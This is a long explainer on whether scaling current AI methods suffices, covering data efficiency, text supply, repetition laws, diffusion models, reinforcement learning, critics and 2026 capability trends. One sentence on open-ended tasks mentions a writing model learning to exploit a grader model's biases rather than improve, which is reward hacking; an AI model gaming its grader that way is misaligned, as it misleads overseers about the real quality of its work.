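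Models also learn far more than any one person does. Llama 3 learned law, chemistry, programming and several languages, and much of its training text has nothing to do with reasoning. In *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the believer says that most of the text that makes models look inefficient is irrelevant material from shopping sites. The sceptic replies that a model with mediocre reasoning after the equivalent of 20,000 years of human reading probably isn't generalising. Models' reasoning has since improved beyond the sceptic's description, but the question about efficiency remains. Training a network on only as much text as a child gets is one way to test how much of the need for data comes from this breadth.

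### Training on child-sized text

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits its main track to 100 million words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) estimates that this is about as many words as an adolescent has been exposed to. The organisers reported that the first year's best entries, which learned by filling in masked words, scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The next year's winner combined masked-word prediction with ordinary left-to-right prediction. Entries that used more computing tended to score higher, although all had the same limit on text.

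These results show that a network can learn a lot of grammar from a human amount of text, but the contest's tests weight grammar heavily. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of the speech that individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. The results also varied a lot from one child's transcripts to another's.

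Even in grammar, networks can generalise differently from children. To turn "The boy who has talked can read" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front. A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Has the boy who talked can read?", an error that children almost never make. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained an LSTM and a transformer on 8.5 million words of speech to children, and both favoured questions based on word order over those based on sentence structure. On this test, the two architectures were more like each other than like a child. The training set was just below the 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by the age of three, so more text might have helped.

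Children also seem to become better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to parents' reports on 1,841 children. In this model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to

t^κ

where t is the child's age. If each hour of speech were equally useful at every age, κ would be 1, and doubling the age would double the odds. The estimates for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even with the lowest of these, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. The equivalent exponent was close to 1 for small transformers trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children.

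If this is right, no single ratio describes how much more data a network needs than a child does, because the child's advantage grows with age. Children may improve because their memory matures and the words they already know help them work out new ones. But the parents reported the words their children said, so some of the acceleration could come from learning to speak rather than learning what words mean.

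### The stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure allows for using some of the text several times. They were 80% confident that developers would reach the point of using all of it between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, has 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026).

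Earlier forecasts were too pessimistic. Epoch's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026, and Patel's sceptic expected this by 2024. The Epoch researchers revised their forecast for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which increased the estimated stock of good text fivefold. Developers also found that they could train on the same text several times, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

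The stock of existing text is about 21 times the size of Llama 3's training set, so a learner could still match Llama 3 if it needed 20 times as much text as a transformer, but not if it needed 1,000 times as much. If the corrected Chinchilla formula still holds at that scale, training a transformer on the whole stock instead of 14 trillion tokens would cut the data term of its loss to about a third.

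The shortage will get worse if recent trends continue. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and pretraining compute quadruples. Over five years, that would mean about 1,000 times as much compute but only 16% more text. The usual rule for dividing compute between parameters and data would call for 32 times as much text.

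### Training on the same text repeatedly

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. As *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes, this was a result for their particular models and data. They replaced the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number:

D′ = U · [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and is estimated at about 15. With that value, four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7U tokens of new text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5U. More passes can never raise the total above 16U.

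The formula assumes that repetition never does any harm, but in practice a network eventually starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this. In its simplest form, their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The third term counts repeated tokens as new. The last term is the penalty, with coefficient P. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases.

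They tested the idea by using each law to choose models for 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, then training those models. For their own law, they used a more detailed version of the penalty.

| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeated text as new | 280 million | 12 | 25.3 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 23.9 |
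| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 22.9 |

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a different penalty, which depends on model size and the amount of unique data but not on the number of passes. The two laws conflict less than they seem to, because Bryant and Liu predict the lowest loss reached during training, while Lovelace and colleagues predict the loss at the end. Stopping at the lowest loss avoids the harm from further passes, but a large model still has too little text. Bryant and Liu's formula also fitted MLPs and convolutional networks well, with different constants for each kind of network. It allows more training steps to reduce the loss without new text, as Liu and Gore argue, but only until the lack of unique data becomes the main limit.

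### Spending more compute on less text

The harm from repeating data depends on the training recipe. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard weight decay reduced the harm from repetition by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard settings, the lowest loss they reached was 3.75, because larger models and more passes over the data eventually made it rise. When they tuned the weight decay for each model size, using about 30 times the usual value for the largest models, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many networks trained from different random seeds lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, probably because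 each network learns somewhat different features.

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that last figure. This number is extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large networks, but the standard recipe would still need 3.75 times as much text to match an actual group of five networks. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave data exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 for all three recipes. If these nearly equal exponents hold at larger scales, a better recipe saves a constant proportion of the data.

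In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with only 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a network during training and taught each new version partly from the predictions of the one before it. They then combined the versions, giving more weight to those that helped most on text kept out of training. After 960 passes over the data in total, the combination performed as well as a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much text.

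That is still equivalent to only 1.3 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training set. The combined model correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. So even with a lot of compute and a strong training recipe, a network trained on a human amount of text is still far from human ability.

### Predicting words in many orders

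Another way to get more out of limited text is to change what the network has to predict. A masked diffusion language model hides a random share of the words in a passage and learns to fill them in from the remaining words on both sides. To write new text, it starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over multiple steps.

A left-to-right model learns to predict each of the seven words in "The box of old letters was heavy" from the words before it, which makes seven tasks. A diffusion model may have to predict any of the seven from any combination of the other six, which makes 7 × 2^6 = 448 tasks. When it trains on the sentence again, it will usually face a different task, such as predicting "box" from "letters" and "heavy". A second pass can therefore teach it something the first did not, much as random cropping lets an image network learn more from the same photographs.

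Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. The left-to-right models were much better after one pass. With 100 million tokens, their loss fell to 3.71 after 50 passes and then rose. The diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving. To check the explanation, the researchers trained left-to-right models on the same text in several shuffled orders. With 16 orders, the loss came close to the diffusion models' loss.

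The crossover also appears in larger experiments. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion. A diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters also overtook a left-to-right model of the same size when both were trained for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. Larger models reached the crossover sooner, and more unique data delayed it.

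In Prabhudesai and colleagues' fit, the compute at which diffusion catches up grows as the number of unique tokens to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much compute. For Llama 3's 14 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7 × 10^30 operations, while Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to reach only 5 × 10^28 in 2028. The estimate is very rough because the formula comes from datasets more than 100,000 times smaller, but it suggests that diffusion's advantage won't appear soon for models trained on most of the web.

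Other researchers doubt that diffusion is better even with limited text. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found that left-to-right models could match diffusion, and sometimes beat it, with more weight decay and with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two kinds of model on 100 million tokens. These are their losses for models with 257 million parameters:

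| Model | Usual weight decay | Heavy weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With heavy weight decay, diffusion's lead disappears, which shows that much of the reported crossover came from left-to-right models with too little protection against memorising. The comparison doesn't show that left-to-right models are better, because Xu and colleagues tuned the weight decay for those models and used the same value for diffusion, and because the figure for diffusion is an upper bound on its loss. Random masking still helped when they added it to a well-tuned left-to-right model's training, by about as much as 1.3 times more text.

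Researchers separately dispute how much compute diffusion needs when text is plentiful. An often-quoted estimate was 16 times as much as left-to-right training. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models and got a similar figure, 17.8, with the older way of scoring. When they calculated the exact loss for the order in which the model fills in words, the figure fell to 12.8. It fell further, to between 3.0 and 7.8, in models with a more efficient design that write short blocks of text from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. The shortest blocks gave the lowest figure, so part of the saving came from making the diffusion models more like left-to-right ones.

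### Turning compute into data

Developers can also generate data, and AlphaZero is the clearest success. It started with the rules of chess and a network with random weights, and played against itself. Before each move, a search looked ahead through possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone would have. The network then learned to imitate the search and to predict who would win, which made the next round of searches stronger. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess, around 240 times as many as a person would play at ten a day for 50 years.

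AlphaZero needed no human games because the rules of chess determine which moves are good, and a system with enough computing power can work out much of what those rules imply. The same is true of mathematics and, to a large extent, of programming. But no system can work out from first principles what a particular patient's blood test will show, however much computing power it has. It has to get that kind of information from the world.

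When a program can check a language model's answers, reinforcement learning plays a similar role to self-play. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training raised a model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%, without any worked solutions from people. Patel's sceptic had said in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning increasing a model's underlying abilities. How far it does so is still debatable, since Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models without this training could solve many of the same problems if they had enough tries.

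Reinforcement learning depends heavily on how good the model is at the start. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves one problem in 100 will produce about ten correct solutions to learn from, while a model that solves one in a billion will almost certainly produce none. Marking an attempt right or wrong supplies at most one bit of information on average, however long the attempt was, and only 0.08 bits when the chance of success is 1%. A network with random weights would therefore learn almost nothing from hard mathematics problems, and pretraining on human text makes the method practical.

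The method is weaker for open-ended tasks, where no program can reliably check the result. Patel's believer argues that a model only has to be better at judging work than at producing it. That is plausible for a short argument, since a flaw can be easier to notice than to avoid. But if one model grades another's essays, the writing model may learn to exploit the grader's biases and the flaws it misses instead of writing better. It may take years to find out whether a business plan or a public policy works. Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably improved abilities only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

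Synthetic text can still help a model learn more from the real text it has. Kim and colleagues trained a network with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of real text, had it generate new text, and then trained a new network of the same size on a mixture of the two. The second network's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of that size. The generated text contained no new facts, so the second network must have made better use of the real text. Training on generated text alone can have the opposite effect, because errors build up and rare patterns disappear.

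### Which learners differ most when data are scarce

The largest differences are between learners with different built-in assumptions. With few images, a network modelled on the visual system matched the brain far better than a transformer did, and more training narrowed the gap. Among language models, changing the training objective or how the model is kept from memorising can matter as much as changing the architecture. The recipes of Kim and colleagues and Mandal and colleagues kept the transformer and helped as much as having roughly 4 to 13 times as much text. By comparison, the translation hybrid with an LSTM decoder needed at most 43% more data than its rivals.

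Developers can make up for differences of this size by using more data, but many fields outside general web text don't have more to use. Ni and colleagues point out that collections of robot logs, medical records and text in less common languages often have only around 500 million tokens. A learner that needs three times as much data can't reach the same level there. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap, because a learner too weak to solve any problems gets no useful data from attempting them.

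The claim about many algorithms is therefore least useful when data is scarce, which is when the choice of learner matters most. It implies only that a weaker learner would catch up if it had more data, which doesn't help a developer who can't get more. When data is plentiful, several learners may reach the same level, and the choice between them is mostly about cost. General language models are moving towards scarcity as compute grows faster than the supply of text, except in fields where they can generate problems and check the answers.

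## Whether scaling current methods is enough

If many learners would work, it is tempting to conclude that AI companies need only continue as they are. Most of them follow the scaling paradigm, which means improving AI mainly by giving much the same methods more compute, parameters, data and training environments. The methods are transformers and their close relatives, which developers pretrain to predict text and then improve through reinforcement learning. The argument that scaling these methods will suffice has three premises:

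1. Many learners would reach high intelligence given enough data.
2. Current methods are among those learners.
3. Developers can collect or generate enough data at a bearable cost.

### What the argument depends on

Even if many different algorithms could reach high intelligence given enough data, that wouldn't establish that current methods are among them. For example, a table of word counts that uses longer contexts as the data grow would eventually predict text as well as possible, but a table limited to two-word contexts never would. The claim does make any sensible method likelier to succeed, but what transformers actually do is much better evidence of whether they will.

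The argument that scaling current methods is enough depends mainly on how much data those methods need and what that data costs. The in-principle version of the claim about many algorithms covers only unlimited data, so someone still has to show that a feasible amount is enough. The in-practice version assumes that people can get enough data for many learners, but current methods might not be among them.

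In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that lowering a model's loss takes very large increases in compute. In the curves OpenAI published in 2020, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. But no method could remove all of that loss, because text is partly unpredictable. With the corrected Chinchilla values, halving only the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute and 6.7 times as much text. Ord cites estimates that training compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third each year. Together, those rates would produce a 49-fold increase in effective compute in about 19 months.

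Text would run out sooner than compute. Meta reported training Llama 3 on just over 15 trillion tokens. From there, the first halving would take about 100 trillion tokens and the second about 670 trillion, more than twice the estimated stock of public text. Further progress would have to come from using text better or from generating data. Nobody knows what loss corresponds to high intelligence, so one more halving could be plenty or far too little.

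The claim about many learners can be true or false whether or not current methods are enough, which gives four cases:

| Would many learners work? | Are current methods enough? | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Systems with very different designs reach similar ability once they have similar data and compute |
| Yes | No | Transformers stall because of a specific obstacle, such as frozen weights or unsuitable data, and several alternatives get past it |
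| No | Yes | Transformers keep improving, while very different learners fall further behind as both scale up |
| No | No | Transformers stall, most proposed replacements stall too, and progress waits for a rare discovery |

Continued progress with transformers is evidence that current methods are enough, but we could see the same progress whether few or many other learning algorithms would also work. To find out which is true, someone would have to train a very different algorithm at the same scale.

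### Learning after training ends

One objection to current methods is that they lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills without losing earlier ones. Companies normally freeze a language model's weights when they release it, so whatever the model works out during a job stays in its context window or notes, while a person's brain keeps changing.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that a long context can't replace learning that changes a model's weights. People can work on a new subject for years, building on ideas that didn't exist when they started. Each step changes the connections in their brains, which slightly changes how they learn in the next step. A model with frozen weights has only those weights and a record of what has happened so far.

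Byrnes also doubts that a model could acquire continual learning by imitating people who are learning. Suppose a model has to predict the moves of a program that teaches itself Go. To predict how the program plays after ten million games, given only a record of those games, the model would have to work out everything the program had learned from them. In effect, it would have to carry out the program's training inside its own layers.

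In the interview with Patel, Dario Amodei replied that models are already very good at learning within a context of a million tokens, and that only the cost of running them limits the context's length. He places this learning somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. But a million tokens is about 800,000 words, or 25 days of ordinary conversation, and many jobs take years to learn. With ordinary attention, a text ten times as long also needs about 100 times as many comparisons between tokens.

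Notes can extend a model's context further, as they extend a person's memory. In ARC's unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when it could keep its hidden reasoning between requests. However, those games are short, and notes preserve only what the model can write down. A surgeon with ten years of practice has skills that a beginner could not learn from any set of notes.

A better reply is that developers don't have to freeze the weights. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that continual learning would happen naturally if developers kept training large models on new data. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples shifts weights that old skills depend on. Mixing some old examples into the new training reduces this forgetting. Gwern added in 2025 that scaling research still strongly supported the prediction, but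 that nobody was using the method in practice. Companies have practical reasons to avoid continual learning, since they would have to keep testing a model that changed every day, and storing separate weights for each customer would be expensive.

If this reply is right, developers freeze weights as a product choice, not because transformers require it. The remaining objection is about data efficiency. Gradient descent usually needs many examples to learn something that a new employee may need to hear only once. If updating the weights from one person's experience takes thousands of times more experience than that person can provide, there won't be enough data to use the method.

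The mathematical results of 2026 count against the strongest form of Byrnes's view. OpenAI ran agents on the Navier–Stokes equations for 88 hours, and they built a long argument in which later steps relied on earlier ones. Founding a new field is a much longer project, so this doesn't settle whether frozen models could work usefully for years.

### What the critics of scaling reject

Amodei accepts all three premises, with some doubt about the third for tasks that nobody can easily check. He wrote about the subject in a 2017 document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and later told Patel that reinforcement learning is now scaling in the same way as pretraining. He compares its current stage to the first GPT model, which generalised poorly to other text because OpenAI had trained it on fiction. GPT-2 generalised better because its training text came from all over the web. Amodei expects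 reinforcement learning to generalise better too as companies move from mathematics contests to a wider range of training tasks.

Many people who favour scaling cite Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. But in a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what would happen in the world, and that they have no goal that would let them discover whether they were right. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, because experience is not limited to what people have written, and he thinks this would be another case of the bitter lesson.

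Patel put a version of Sutton's objection to Amodei, arguing that if a model had the core of human learning, companies wouldn't need to build special environments to teach it Excel or a web browser. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, as broad web text did in pretraining, not to cover every skill. Both could be partly right. Reinforcement learning now gives language models goals and feedback, which weakens Sutton's complaint that they have none. But if companies have to keep building new environments in every field, the method still needs a lot of data.

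David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, agrees with Sutton about learning from experience. In April 2026 he raised over $1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The company aims to build systems that learn by trial and error without imitating human data. AlphaZero shows that this can work in board games, where self-play always provides an opponent about as strong as the learner. Even a very weak learner therefore wins about half its games and gets useful feedback from them. Hard mathematics problems don't adjust to a beginner's level in this way, so in most fields Silver's company will need another source of tasks that start easy and get harder.

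Yann LeCun objects mainly to the training objective. He left Meta in 2025 after saying that scaling language models would not produce human-level AI, and he founded AMI Labs, which has also raised over $1 billion. His alternative is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns each part of a video into a list of numbers and learns to predict the list for a hidden part from the lists for the visible parts. A JEPA can ignore details such as leaves moving in the background, which a model that predicts pixels has to account for. Its training also has to prevent it from giving every part the same list, which would make the prediction trivial.

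LeCun wants such a system to serve as a world model, which predicts how actions change the world so that an agent can plan. A robot using one of Meta's JEPA models learned to move objects it had not seen before. Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary next-word prediction also produces world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. Later, transformers in another experiment gave almost perfect driving directions for New York, but the map implied by their internal representations included impossible streets.

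Sutton, Silver and LeCun could all accept that many architectures would work. Meta's JEPA models are largely built from transformers. These critics reject the data or the objective, so evidence that architecture matters little doesn't address their arguments.

Yuan Cao, the head of Unreasonable Labs, doubts that neural networks alone can produce truly new concepts. His company combines language models with explicit symbols and rules. In one demonstration, its system designed a strong, flexible sheet for 3D printing, based on a butterfly's wing. A writer and an editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, so neither result shows much about inventing new concepts.

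Other researchers think that scaling has worked but may not be enough on its own. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said that the field was now returning to an age of research, with much bigger computers. In 2025 he predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

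### The 2026 record of pretraining

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released data on the company's pretraining progress. He disclosed the loss of its base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning, on test data from OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of one large predictor.

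overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since gone below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of perplexity, going from 0.99 to 0.76 means choosing between the equivalent of 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

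METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, analysed 13 of the models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

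Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Let R be the reducible loss, γ the exponent for compute, and g the growth rate of effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Then

rate at which loss falls = γ · g · R

R shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in effective compute produces ever smaller reductions in loss. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the product of γ and g has to rise sevenfold, or more if R has shrunk. The estimates that Ord cites combine to give growth in effective compute of about 12-fold a year. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing at that rate and γ stayed the same, it would have had to grow 12^7-fold, or about 36 million-fold, a year instead.

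A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that base models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved those problems, it could apply the accumulated research at once and use the computing capacity that had built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

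METR's two lines give an average fall of about 0.05 a year over the whole four years, less than a third of the recent rate. Anthropic's record also fits the explanation that OpenAI was mostly catching up. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, and its fall seems to have sped up less than OpenAI's, though the two companies used different test data. If this explanation is right, the 2026 rate won't last.

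Some of the change may also come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are 10% longer on average, an equally good model will have a loss per token about 10% higher. Without a correction, this would hide progress in the earlier period and exaggerate the later speed-up. Companies can also lower the loss on code without improving the learner, by putting more code in the training text.

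The published data don't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from scale. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate them. Estimates for earlier years suggest that both mattered. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. They range from about three to four times a year. Compute itself grew about fourfold a year, so the two contributed roughly equally.

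The record is therefore good evidence that pretraining still produces gains, which supports the premise about current methods. It is weaker evidence that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. If two years of research produced much of the improvement in 2026, details of the method mattered a great deal, even though the basic design stayed the same.

### Abilities that the loss doesn't measure

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect much of what has made models more capable. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan makes the same point about pretraining loss in general. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science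 officer and was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much models with downloadable weights improve without a lower pretraining loss. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the frontier's progress would therefore have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. The result may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

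The capability indexes also didn't jump in 2026 as OpenAI's loss did. METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use long answers and chains of reasoning. Progress in one can hide a lack of progress in the other. This would explain why capability scores kept rising while pretraining stalled, and why they didn't jump when pretraining recovered.

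The timing of earlier speed-ups also suggests that reinforcement learning caused them. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Some people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems helping with research, but each company's models may have sped up just once, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning.

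All this makes current methods look stronger, because they include reinforcement learning. If more of the progress comes from practice than from text, "enough data" mainly means enough tasks with reliable feedback.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, the longest time horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in under two years.

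In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. On METR's trend, that would move the date of any milestone by about four months. A bigger uncertainty is whether a trend on software tasks applies to other work.

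Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

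A shortage of data could explain this gap, since feedback on open-ended work is slow and unreliable. Amodei has some doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as a mission to Mars or a novel. He still gives a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, because he already sees skills from checkable tasks carrying over to others. METR also finds that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. The gap makes it less certain that there will be enough data for open-ended work, but it doesn't show that current methods can't do such work.

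### A better learner could overtake the transformer

If many learning algorithms can work, the transformer's success is weak evidence that it is the best of them. Suppose there are 20 plausible designs, and researchers adopt the first one that works and runs fast on existing chips. If 15 of the 20 can work, that design's success shows only that it is one of the 15, whereas it would have to be the best if no other design could work. The transformer did beat the older designs researchers compared it with, but they have tried few others at the same scale.

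In 2022, Gwern expected the differences between attention, convolutions and MLPs to "wash out at scale", so that developers might as well use the simplest. In 2025 he added that MLPs were surprisingly competitive in research but had remained clearly inferior. Some companies are looking for alternatives to the transformer anyway. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, to study new architectures.

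Ord argues that the poor returns from scaling make it more likely that something better exists. People become intelligent without an internet's worth of text. If someone found a learning algorithm with much better returns, companies could run it in the data centres they already have, and AI could improve abruptly. With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, an algorithm that needed a hundredth of the data would cut the data term of the loss to less than a fifth of its current value without any new text.

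The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone cautions that people may be better only at learning things that matter in the human world, such as recognising faces and making social decisions, rather than at learning in general. A learner with the same built-in biases might then have no advantage in predicting how a protein folds.

A better learner could also be hard to recognise, because one that improves faster with compute may still do worse in small experiments. Transformers, for example, do worse than LSTMs at very low levels of compute. A company would have to spend heavily on a design that looked inferior, and it has little reason to do so while transformers are still improving.

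### What follows for forecasts

Many people assume that if AI needs a new paradigm, human-level systems must be a long way off. Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait for an event is about as long as the time since the last one. His figures fit the formula

chance of waiting longer than t years = a/(a + t)

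where a is the number of years since the last comparable advance.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and language models, 9 years ago | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 16 years ago | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives the figures for 25% and 50%, which support his conclusion that a new paradigm could come soon. The last column, calculated with the same formula, shows that the wait could also be very long. The rule is crude, and he expects faster progress than it implies because there are now many more researchers and AI can help them.

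This can be combined with Hassabis's estimate. If there is a 50% chance that no big idea is missing, and otherwise exactly one is missing that is about as important as the transformer, then the chance that nothing will be missing in three years is about 63%. That is 50% plus half of the 25% chance that such an idea is found by then. The total would be lower if two ideas were missing.

Alexander also expects little delay after the discovery. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the hardware. This argument is convincing for a new learner that trains on the same text, but less so for world models, which need different data. The head of Odyssey, which builds world models, compares today's versions to GPT-2. Video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text, and startups are paying people to film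 themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

If many different algorithms could reach high intelligence given enough data, forecasters should base their predictions mainly on the supply of compute, data and training tasks. They should also allow for a sudden jump in capability, because a more efficient algorithm could make much better use of the resources companies already have.

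### Who could build such systems

If data and compute matter more than secret methods, secrecy gives the leading companies little protection. A rival with enough money could use a somewhat different algorithm and reach a similar level. The main barriers would be chips, electricity and data that others can't get, including private training environments and records of how customers use a model. If only a few algorithms work, a stolen or leaked method could matter much more.

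A large gain in data efficiency would change who can build powerful AI systems. An organisation that needed a hundredth of the data, and correspondingly less compute, might build one without a giant data centre. Rules that apply only to the largest training runs would then not cover that system.

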